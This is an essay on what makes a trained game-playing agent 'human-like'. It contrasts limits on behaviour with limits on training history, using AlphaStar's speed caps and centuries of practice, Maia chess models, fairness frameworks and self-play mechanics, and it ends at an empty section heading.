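# Constraining how an agent learns versus constraining how it behaves: when does a trained agent count as human-like?

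## A StarCraft agent with 200 years of practice and human speed limits

AlphaStar is a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In October 2019 its developer, Google's AI company DeepMind, announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's European ladder. It played under limits on its speed and its view of the map, which professional players had helped set. DeepMind estimated that it had practised for about 200 years.

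AI research has advanced a lot since AlphaStar, but AlphaStar is still a good place to start on a question that also comes up with simulated drivers and language models. If a person could do everything an agent does, but no person could have learned to do it the way the agent did, is the agent human-like? The answer depends on whether "human-like" describes only how the agent behaves or also how it learned to behave that way.

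In StarCraft, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Both players act at once, in real time, and each can see what the other is doing only near their own units. A game takes around ten minutes and thousands of actions. Players call the fine control of units in battle "micro", and a player with very good micro can beat a larger army, so fast and accurate clicking is a big advantage.

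### How AlphaStar learned

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network that takes in everything the agent has seen and done since the start of the game and outputs a probability for each possible next action. A run is one whole sequence of decisions, which here is a game. The learning process consists of the data, practice, rewards and network updates that produce the policy. The training history is the record of what the agent learned from and how much of it there was.

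AlphaStar's training began with imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what a human did next in a recorded game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind trained the network on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Nature). The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players, which was better than there was reason to expect, because an imitator's errors can compound. As Irpan (2019) explained in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, a small mistake takes the imitator into a position that the recorded experts never reached, where it has nothing to copy and makes a worse mistake. If the expected error per step is ε, the worst-case error over T steps grows as T²ε, and a StarCraft game has many steps.

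DeepMind then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a reward (for AlphaStar, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to better results more likely. The agent learned through self-play, meaning that it played against current or past copies of itself. In a game like this one, simple self-play tends to cycle. The agent learns a strategy, then the counter to it, then the counter to the counter, and by then may have forgotten how to beat the original. To address this, DeepMind created a league in which twelve agents trained at a time, and the system regularly added frozen copies of them as further opponents. The three main agents, one for each playable race, spent about a third of their games on the latest main agents and most of the rest on past members of the league, with more games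 against those they found hardest to beat. The other nine were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 distinct players.

Human data did not drop out at this stage. The main agents earned extra reward for following build orders sampled from human games, and all agents paid a penalty whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions *a*, the definition is

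$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as P puts more probability on actions that are rare under Q. Suppose that in some position the imitation-trained policy attacks or retreats with probability 0.5 each, and that after more practice the agent attacks with probability 0.9 and retreats with probability 0.1. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.51 nats, so the order matters.

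The agents needed the pull towards human play to become strong, not only to look human. In a smaller version of the experiment, agents that used all of the human data reached 1,540 on the team's internal rating scale, compared with 149 for agents that used none.

### The dispute over speed

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar to the public in January 2019, with recordings of ten games from the previous month. The agent had beaten two Team Liquid professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, though TLO was not playing his usual race. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, well below either professional, with an average reaction delay of 350 milliseconds. DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions, not faster clicking.

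Many viewers doubted this, with some reason. Irpan (2019) listed DeepMind's caps as 600 actions a minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The first cap allows 50 actions in 5 seconds, and an agent could take all 50 in a single second. Viewers saw the game's counter reach 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute during bursts. Irpan attributed their anger less to the speed than to a broken "implied contract". DeepMind had told the audience that the agent kept within human limits, and the audience took this to mean that it would do nothing a human couldn't, but it did. OpenAI's agents for the game Dota 2 had drawn a similar complaint.

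The most careful measurements came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, analyzed the replays in 5-second slices. By these measurements, MaNa was faster than AlphaStar in their second game, averaging 270 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 180 and peaking at 615 to AlphaStar's 495.

MaNa and AlphaStar used their actions differently. MaNa peaked early on, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between hotkeys that select groups of units. AlphaStar peaked in battle, where each action was a precise order to a particular unit. Over the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found fourteen stretches of combat in which the agent averaged more than 400 actions a minute for 5 seconds, and six in which it passed 500. In fifteen replays of games between human professionals, players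 often reached 550 to 600 outside combat but mostly peaked between 200 and 350 in combat, where Korzekwa could not find one who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 without padding. The sample is small, and Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye what counted as combat. Still, the gap is wide, and it occurs in combat, where games are won. DeepMind's averages were correct but did not address the complaint. Five days after the broadcast, the company added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded both players'.

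Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic quoted by Boing Boing, suspected that the loose caps were a side effect of imitation. Human players click far more than they need to, and he thought an agent trained on their replays would pick up the habit and then be hampered by a tight cap. If he was right, training the agent to imitate people led indirectly to play that no person could match. He was guessing from outside DeepMind, though, and later that year DeepMind got an agent to play well under a much tighter cap.

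### The limits of the later version

Vinyals and colleagues concede that nobody has an accepted definition of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers. They settled the conditions for the October version in consultation with professional players and with employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher. The conditions were these:

- **View.** The agent saw the game through a camera-like window, as a human does, and had to spend actions on moving it. Outside the window it got only limited information about enemy units.
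- **Action rate.** It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of October, explains the counting: one action covers a selection, a command and a target, and registers as up to three on the game's own counter. Moving the camera uses up an action as well.
- **Delay.** About 110 milliseconds passed between a frame of the game and the agent's response to it. The agent also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise.

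These are per-decision limits, each bounding a single action or a short burst of actions. The limit of 22 actions in 5 seconds is less than half the January cap of 50, if both count actions the same way. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun in *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that there were also limits over longer windows, to keep the average reasonable. On the ladder, the agent playing Protoss, one of the game's three races, averaged 205 actions a minute and peaked at 621, while the human players averaged 234 and peaked at 1,814.

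TLO was the main judge of whether the setup was fair. He found that the agent's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve, and that the agent now missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He was also a co-author of the paper, so his judgment was not independent. MaNa, who was not an author, said that the caps made for compelling games and that he could still spot weaknesses.

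The limits changed the agent's strategy as well as its speed. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the caps, the agent would often favour one type of unit and win with a single perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more varied soon after the caps took effect. An experiment in the Nature paper also suggests that the limits affected more than speed. Lowering the cap made agents weaker, but so did raising it above AlphaStar's level, possibly because the agents spent their training refining their control of individual units (micro).

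The agent still received exact numbers where a person sees a picture, and it could select any set of units directly, while people have to rely on hotkeys. Ladder opponents did not know which accounts were AlphaStar's, but some worked it out. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games, then saw actions in the replays that would be very hard, if not impossible, for a person. Korzekwa mentions the more obvious clue that the player in those replays never used control groups, which practically everyone does at that level.

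Even with these limits, the agent won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents and finished above 99.8% of ranked players, with a Grandmaster rating for each race. It still did not match the very best humans.

### The amount of practice

No condition on that list concerns how the agent learned. AlphaStar's results show the effect of leaving this open. DeepMind put three snapshots of the agent on the ladder. After imitation alone it was in the top 16% of players, after 27 days in the league it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days it was in the top 0.15%. The cap on actions does not explain this improvement. In a separate test, the cap made no difference to the imitation-trained agent's strength, so that agent already had all the speed it could use but lacked practice against the league.

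According to DeepMind's January post, each agent in the league had up to 200 years of play, or about 10 million games at ten minutes each. Vinyals gave Rock Paper Shotgun the same rough figure for the October version. That figure may be too low. Vinyals and colleagues report that the computers training each agent processed about 50,000 of its steps a second and used each batch of experience twice. If they kept that up for 44 days, and each step averaged 370 milliseconds of game time, each agent had over a thousand years of play. The comparison below uses the 200-year figure.

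A professional who plays eight hours a day, every day, for ten years accumulates about 3.3 years of continuous play, or some 175,000 ten-minute games. AlphaStar's 200 years is sixty times as much, and would take a person on the same schedule 600 years. Even the 971,000 replays used in the imitation stage, at ten minutes each, would take about 18 years to watch without a break.

Hours are a crude measure for comparing human practice with the agent's, because a human comes to StarCraft already knowing what an army is and why one might retreat, and learns more from each game than a network does. But a sixtyfold difference is hard to attribute to the choice of unit alone, and the practice also affected how the agent played. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional whom DeepMind quoted in October, said the agent had the speed of the best players but "strategies and a style that are entirely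 its own", and he attributed its strangeness to the league.

Practice has continued to matter in StarCraft since AlphaStar. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour each to write a program that plays the older game StarCraft: Brood War. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it ran against the strongest opponents.

### Two candidate requirements

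Someone who wants an agent to be human-like could be asking for either of two things.

Under one criterion, which limits the learning process, an agent counts as human-like only if it learned from roughly the kind and amount of experience a person could have had. AlphaStar had at least sixty times too much experience to meet this criterion, and limiting its clicking speed would not change that.

The other is a limit on the finished policy alone. The agent qualifies if its behavior stays within what people do, or could do, regardless of how it learned. The October version comes close to this, though the exact numbers and missing control groups are still open to argument. The policy to examine is also well defined, because Blizzard told players in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would not learn from its games against them.

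Anyone can check how the finished policy behaves by studying the ladder replays that DeepMind released, as Korzekwa did with the January games. Checking how the agent learned requires records that only the developer holds. For AlphaStar, the public figure for total practice is a round-number estimate from its developers.

When a constraint applies does not determine whether it limits how an agent learns or how it behaves. The KL penalty operates during training, but it constrains behaviour, because it pulls the policy towards human play without limiting how many games the agent may use to get there.

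## What "human-like" can require: behaviour, training history or both

AlphaStar's October version came close to meeting a human limit on behaviour but exceeded a human limit on practice by a factor of at least sixty. Whether it counts as human-like depends partly on what the word means. Some hold that behaviour is enough. Others think training history also counts, because skill means something different when practice is unlimited. Another possible view is that the answer depends on why someone wants a human-like agent.

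### The case for judging behaviour alone

Alan Turing gave this view its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted this game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

In Turing's imitation game, typing hides what the machine looks like, and Turing expected the machine to hide some of its abilities too. In one sample exchange, the answerer takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and is out by 100. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game well would make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. He also suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, but only as a practical way to make one that could pass, and a machine that produced its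 answers differently would still pass.

People already judge each other this way, at least in games. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveling the Playing Field*, a study of matches between humans and machines, that human contests use weight classes, disability leagues and drug bans to regulate what competitors can perceive and do, and usually treat other differences as skill. People may praise a player for having practised more than the opponent but may see the same advantage as unfair in a machine, which is a double standard on the behavioural view.

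There is some justification for the double standard of counting practice against agents but not against humans. Human rivals differ in how much they practise, but all of them are limited to one lifetime, and a player who loses to a harder worker could in principle have worked harder. No StarCraft professional could have matched AlphaStar's 200 years of play. Some human contests also separate people by experience, for example through novice divisions.

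Regulators have adopted a behavioural standard for self-driving cars. The UN approved the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reported that the January draft required a system to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", and the adopted rules keep that benchmark. Unlike Turing's game, the benchmark sets a minimum level of performance, so a car that brakes faster than any person could may satisfy it, while a car that drives exactly like a tired commuter does not. It isn't obvious how to apply the benchmark. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal from the month before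 the vote, would have manufacturers explain how they determine the careful driver's level of safety, and would allow approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour.

The rules also cover development. Manufacturers need audited safety management systems that cover a vehicle's full life cycle, and credible test environments, including virtual ones, UN News (2026) reported. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, adds that a driving system cannot rely on self-modifying, real-time learning, which presumably keeps the policy on the road the same as the one inspectors assessed. None of these requirements limits how much a car can practise, so a manufacturer could train one on a million years of simulated driving and still comply. The audits cover how carefully the company worked, not whether the car learned as a person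 does.

The philosopher Ned Block made a famous objection to judging intelligence by behaviour in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them in a table. Whenever the judge in a Turing test types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and types its next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it about as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

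Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the claim that behaviour settles whether something thinks. Smaller lookup tables do exist. Chess programmers have worked out the best achievable result for all of the hundreds of trillions of positions with seven or fewer pieces, and a program can play those endings perfectly by looking up the answers.

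Block's machine gives us a reason to examine how an agent works inside, but not quite a reason to examine its training history. The machine is unthinking because it looks up its replies in a table, and it would be just as unthinking if someone had somehow filled that table from a single lifetime of talk. Two agents with very different histories could also work the same way inside.

### The case for counting training history

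The argument that training history itself matters starts from how little practice people need. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) discussed DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen. DQN had about 924 hours of play on each game, while the professional player who served as the human benchmark had about two. A person who knows one of these games can also switch at once to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend, whereas DQN would have had to train again.

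In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet made this into a general complaint about AI testing. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, and that such skill is poor evidence of an ability to learn. His example is a table that stores situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Because any video game can supply endless situations, the table can become arbitrarily good at the game without getting any better at situations unlike those it holds. The table resembles Block's machine, except that its entries come from experience.

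Chollet also explains why skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to other things. This inference depends on an assumption about how the player learned, which fails for an agent that has practised for centuries, so the same skill is much weaker evidence of that agent's intelligence.

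Chollet used the example of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top human players. Within days of the agents' public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat them reliably. Chollet calls the agents very brittle, which seems a little harsh given the fuller figures in Canaan and colleagues. Over four days of public play, the agents won 99.4% of their competitive games, although one human team beat them ten times in a row.

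Chollet proposed to measure intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill. (His benchmark for this, ARC, has since reached a third version, ARC-AGI-3.) One ingredient of the formal definition is generalisation difficulty, which measures how much of a task's solution remains to be found after training:

$$GD=\frac{H(\text{solution}\mid\text{best training solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

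H(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it starts from t. A value near 0 means that training provided nearly all of the solution, and a value of 1 means that training didn't help.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich identifies a flaw in Chollet's measure. Program lengths depend on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language adds at most a constant, but a constant can greatly change a ratio. Gurevich gives the example of a task whose difficulty, a ratio of two program lengths, is 1/100. In a language that makes both programs a million units longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, although the task and the training are the same. He also doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning,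 though he accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. His criticism counts against Chollet's number, but not against the observation that unlimited practice makes skill weaker evidence of intelligence.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, which is what a system does under particular conditions, from competence, which is what it knows or is able to do. For example, people who miss a tiny change to an image of a cat may know what a cat looks like but have eyes that can't detect the change. Firestone therefore recommends putting human-like limits on machines before comparing them with people, or machine-like limits on people. AlphaStar's caps on speed and view fit this advice. They make the comparison of performance more informative but don't change what the agent knows, so an agent that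 performs like a person under a cap can still know things that no person has had time to learn.

One seemingly strong reply to the historical view is that it is unclear where a learner's training history begins. A person new to Atari already has a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience with objects, enemies and falling. A modern chess student learns openings that engines worked out over millions of games. Chollet proposes listing the prior knowledge that humans and agents each have and controlling for it. This is sensible for a benchmark of small puzzles but much harder to do for StarCraft.

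The other reply is that the evidence for the historical view is behavioural. Lake and colleagues point to what DQN can't do when the aim changes, and Chollet points to Dota games that the agents lost. If DQN had switched aims as easily as a person, its 924 hours would bother few people. This suggests that history matters mainly as a sign of what an agent will do in untried situations. Chollet partly grants this, since he accepts skill at a task as the right measure when people only want the system to handle that task as specified.

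### Seven kinds of fairness

In most arguments about whether a match was fair, people mix up complaints about the finished agent with complaints about how it was trained. The seven dimensions that Canaan and colleagues propose help separate the two. The last column of the table is an addition to their list.

| Dimension | What the two sides would have to share | What a limit would apply to |
|---|---|---|
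| Input | The same information, such as pixels on a screen | Behaviour |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | Behaviour |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, fatigue and stress | Behaviour |
| Compute | The same computing power, energy or cost | Behaviour during play, history during training |
| Knowledge | The same opening books, tables and pre-trained networks | History, or behaviour if the agent consults them during play |
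| Experience | The same time spent on this game and related ones | History |
| Common sense | The same general knowledge, such as that dragons are dangerous | History |

The conditions on AlphaStar covered input and output, which hardly matter in chess or Go. A human placed the stones for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and as Canaan and colleagues remark, a robot arm would not have made it a better player or the match fairer. The complaints about board games are therefore about the other five dimensions, and they concern history much more than the complaints about StarCraft did.

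Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need an artificial player essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a full history of human-like experiences. They are right if fairness means equality on all seven dimensions, but by that standard two humans can't have a fair match either. A fifteen-year-old chess player and a fifty-year-old one differ in experience, knowledge and stamina, yet they still play each other.

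A more usable standard would require the agent to fall within the range of human variation on each dimension that matters to the game. An agent without a body could meet it. AlphaStar would fail because it has centuries of practice, and probably also because it lacks common-sense knowledge such as what a dragon is. These failures don't cancel out, because nobody has a way to weigh one against the other. Canaan and colleagues' conclusion is correct in the narrower sense that people can check fairness on each dimension, but "fair overall" has no agreed meaning. They were disputing the bigger claim that winning a game shows human-level intelligence, and they don't think game results are worthless without complete fairness.

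### Two agents with the same policy

Suppose two agents have the same policy, so after any sequence of observations they give each action the same probability. One learned from about as much experience as a person could have had, and the other played against itself for 200 years. Does it make sense to call only the first human-like?

If two agents have the same policy but different training histories, no test of behaviour can tell them apart. This includes tests of how quickly they learn an unfamiliar game, provided the learning happens within a run, because a policy covers how an agent acts on everything it has observed so far. Further training might make them behave differently, because different networks can produce the same policy, and the same update could change those networks in different ways.

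Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), argued that history can matter even here. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks home and greets his friends. Davidson held that the copy doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and means nothing by its words, because it never learned them. He may be right about meaning and memory, but his view is awkward as a test of whether an agent is human-like. If an engineer copies the human-scale learner's file to another computer, the copy has never practised, yet it would be odd to call it less human-like than the original. A test based on history would therefore have to count the original's training as the copy's history, so "history" would mean where the policy came from rather than what this particular agent has been through.

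Training history still affects what each agent is evidence for. The human-scale learner shows that some learning process can reach this level of skill with as much experience as a person gets, while the self-play agent shows only that 200 years of experience is enough. The first result would interest a psychologist or anyone who wanted to use that learning process on another task.

The example also assumes that the agents have the same policy, which nobody could check in full. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a large test set has about a million. For real agents, "the same policy" can only mean the same behaviour on the inputs that somebody tested. On all other inputs, training history is part of the evidence about what the agents will do, so it matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour.

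### Maia, a chess model with too much practice

Maia is a family of neural networks that predict which move a human chess player will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine of them on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each model learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow band of skill ratings. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900, and the site's average rating was 1525. The researchers tested the models on about 500,000 positions from each band. At their peak, the selected models for which the paper reports peak scores predicted the human's move between 50.8% and 52.9% of the time. They did best on players near the level they had trained on.

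Ordinary chess engines did much worse. Stockfish, the leading engine, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and Leela, an open-source program that learns by self-play, matched at most 46%. Weakening the engines didn't help. Chess sites make Stockfish beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but the strongest version tested best predicted the moves of nearly all players, including weak ones. Versions of Leela from early in self-play are also weaker, and using one amounts to capping its experience. The weakest version tested matched at most 26% of human moves, so less practice made Leela worse at chess without making it play like a human beginner.

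According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 12 million self-play games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Training on the same number of human games produced models that choose the moves of ordinary club players. The source of the games therefore mattered far more for human-like behaviour than the number of games.

In any case, the number is far more than a person could play. Someone who played 30 games a day for 50 years would play about 550,000 games. Each of the original Maia models was trained on about 22 times that total. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used about 300 times that total to train a single network for all skill levels. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*, and also report the older models' scores on a common test of 884,049 positions.

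| Model | Human games used in training | Match rate when introduced | Match rate on the common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 12 million for each of nine models | 50.8–52.9% (peaks of selected models) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 169 million (9.1 billion positions) | 53.25% | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Lichess blitz games, January 2023 to July 2025 | 57.1% | 57.1% |

The common test uses blitz, a fast form of chess, but Maia-2 was trained on slower games, so the table probably understates its progress. Tang and colleagues trained a second copy of Maia-2 on only the original Maia's data, and it scored 52.74%. They attribute 73% of the gain over the best older model to the new design and 27% to the extra games. Those games took the model even further past a human amount of experience, and they made its behaviour slightly more human.

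A match rate of 57% should be judged against the highest rate possible, which is below 100% because players at the same level choose different moves. Tang and colleagues point out that even one player won't always repeat a choice in the same position. If 55% of players would make the most popular move in some position, a perfect model of those players scores 55% there. The highest possible score overall is the most popular move's share averaged over all positions, which nobody knows. Monroe and colleagues suspect that it is only about 50% for weak and middling players. Stronger players are easier to match. In *Matilda* (2026), which tested the models on slower games, Maia-3 scored 52.1% for players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% for those rated 2500 to 2800.

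Match rates can also hide play that isn't human-like. If 60% of players find the right move in each of a set of positions and the rest make assorted mistakes, a model that always plays the most likely move matches 60% of their moves without making any mistakes, although every player makes some. To see whether a model makes mistakes as people do, researchers have to sample moves according to its probabilities and examine their quality.

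Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, did this for players who were running out of time. The Maia models don't take clock times as input, and their developers left out moves made after a player first dropped below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu trained two matching networks on games that included time trouble, and gave clock times to only one. Overall, the networks' match rates differed by 0.73 percentage points. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people made serious mistakes on 11.6% of moves, the network with clock times on 11.4%, and the network without them on 9.5%. People averaged 1.2 seconds on such moves, while the network without clock times predicted 3.1.

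Match rates are no better at capturing individuals. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that further training Maia-2 on particular players' games raised accuracy by only 0.5%, and treats this as a sign that move accuracy reveals little about style.

Maia's behaviour is therefore human-like in some respects but not others, and its training history is not human-like at all. Requiring a human-scale history means rejecting Maia, and we would do no better with an early version of Leela. This is a serious drawback if the goal is to predict human moves.

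Firestone's distinction also applies to Maia-2, which takes the player's rating as an input so that the same network can play like a beginner or an expert. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read chess concepts, such as Stockfish's assessment of the position, from the network's internal activity. For concepts that depend on skill, the classifiers did worse after the layers where the rating enters than before them. After those layers, they did better at higher ratings. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 computes more about the position than it uses when it plays a beginner's move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) investigates the same possibility by changing only the rating and examining the network's internal concepts separately from its choice of move.

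### What different purposes require

Maia's mixed results are easier to judge with a purpose in mind. For a fair contest, the organisers have to decide which advantages are a legitimate part of the game. Canaan and colleagues note that physical strength is an unfair advantage in chess but is what weightlifting is meant to test. In most games, limiting the agent's input and output is enough, because players already accept differences in practice as part of skill. The organisers should still tell the audience how much the agent practised, especially if they present a win as a feat of learning.

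A scientific model of people has to match the thing it models, whether that is their behaviour or how they learn it. Maia is a reasonable model of the moves people choose, even though it trained on 12 million games, but it is a poor model of how people come to play chess. By changing the rating, a researcher can make Maia-2 produce something like a player's improvement over the years. Tang and colleagues found that its probability of choosing the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. But Maia-2 did not go through those stages itself, because it saw games from every level during the same training. A theory of how people learn chess has to explain how they learn from the amount of chess they actually see, so a model of that learning needs a limit on its training history.

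Someone who wants a predictable partner cares about how it behaves in the situations they will face together, including the bad ones. The network without a clock would be a confusing partner in a time scramble because its play wouldn't get worse when everyone else started to blunder, and its average match rate gives little warning of this. Training history helps show which situations to test, but for this purpose a good test in time trouble is more useful than a limit on training games.

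Human-like performance helps least with the last purpose, limiting dangerous ability. Maia-2 looks harmless when it plays at a beginner's rating, but changing one input makes it stronger. A per-decision limit has the same weakness if someone can remove it. Competence is what matters, and testers have to look for it by trying to get the agent's best performance with the limits off. A cap on experience restricts competence more directly than a cap on clicks does, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on competence either, because an agent that learned more efficiently than people do could surpass them within a human lifetime of practice.

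A fair objection to letting an agent's purpose decide what "human-like" requires is that purposes change. A company may train an agent as a sparring partner and later sell it as a model of human learning. If the new purpose concerns only behaviour, the company can test the policy again. If it also concerns training history, the company needs to have kept records from the start, because agents with the same policy can have different histories and nobody can work out the history from the finished policy.

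## How long practice improves play that stays within human limits

A cap on an agent's speed or view limits which actions it can take, but practice still improves how well it chooses among them. An agent could therefore beat every human opponent using only moves that a person could have made.

### From practice games to better choices

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent simple enough to follow step by step. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread their armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. Each turn lasts half a second, and a player may use it to move the army on one square to a neighbouring square, so nobody can make more than two moves a second.

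The agent starts with a randomly initialised network and no human games, and training repeats a loop:

1. The current policy plays both sides of hundreds of games at once. It draws each move at random according to its own probabilities, so it tries different moves in similar positions.
2. A second output of the network predicts who will win from each position. By comparing these predictions with what happened next, the algorithm estimates each move's "advantage", meaning how much better or worse it turned out than expected.
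3. The algorithm adjusts the network to make moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.
4. The new policy plays the next batch of games.

A single batch is noisy evidence, so the algorithm removes any incentive to change a move's probability by more than 20% of its current value in one round. At that pace, a good move that the policy tried 1% of the time would take about 22 rounds to reach 50%. The larger training runs lasted at least 39,000 rounds. After training, the network's weights hold what the agent learned, and the agent can use all of it within a half-second turn.

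Long practice helps partly because many good choices are only slightly better than the alternative. Suppose one option wins 52% of games and another wins 50%. To tell them apart from results alone, a player would need about 5,000 games with each, enough to make the gap twice its standard error. Playing those 10,000 games at ten a day would take almost three years, and would settle only one choice in one kind of position. People learn from far fewer games because they reason about why a move works, but reasoning can miss a difference of two percentage points.

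Small choices also combine into a huge number of possible runs. Forty decisions with two ordinary options each, such as attacking or waiting, give 2⁴⁰ runs, or about 1.1 trillion. A person could carry out any one of them, so a speed limit excludes none, but some will work much better than others. Even 163 million games of self-play, the total for a Stratego agent described below, would cover at most 0.015% of them. Self-play can still find good runs because it learns about individual decisions rather than whole runs. If each choice could be judged on its own, forty comparisons would be enough to find the best run. Choices in real games affect one another, but a network can still apply what it learned in one position to similar ones.

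The agent also has to choose well every time. A player who errs once in 20 decisions has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of making 100 decisions without error. For a player who errs once in 200, the chance is 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰). The second player's accuracy is only 4.5 percentage points higher, but that player is about a hundred times as likely to finish the run without a mistake. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but human errors tend to cluster when a player is tired or short of time, which makes flawless runs more common than the formula predicts. In most games, players can also make some mistakes and still succeed.

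### What a few better moves are worth in chess

Research on cheating in chess shows roughly how much a few better choices can achieve. A player who gets a hint from an engine moves no faster and makes a move that was already available. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other, both weakened to a rating of 1500, which is past the beginner stage for a person. A full-strength copy could replace a few of White's moves.

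Keren compared three ways of timing the hints. The helper could step in at random. It could step in whenever its own move would raise White's expected score by more than a set threshold. Or it could estimate what a hint would be worth later in the game and wait if a better moment was likely. The table gives White's average score over a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without hints, White scored 0.515.

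| Hints allowed | Random timing | Threshold | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

A single random hint made no useful difference, while one well-timed hint was worth more than five random ones. The Elo rating system puts these gains on a familiar scale. It predicts that a player rated *d* points above an opponent will average

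$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

By this formula, one well-timed hint was worth about 140 rating points and two were worth about 255. People would gain less, because players rated about 1500 on Lichess are worse than the weakened engine at turning a good position into a win. Keren estimates that a person with one hint would score 0.63.

The helper had to examine every position to find the one where a hint mattered, so these scores reflect good timing as well as good moves. An agent that plays the whole game itself doesn't need to ration its good moves. The experiment also can't measure how much practice helps, because Stockfish finds many of its moves by calculating ahead during the game.

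### Tests at human speed, 2018 to 2022

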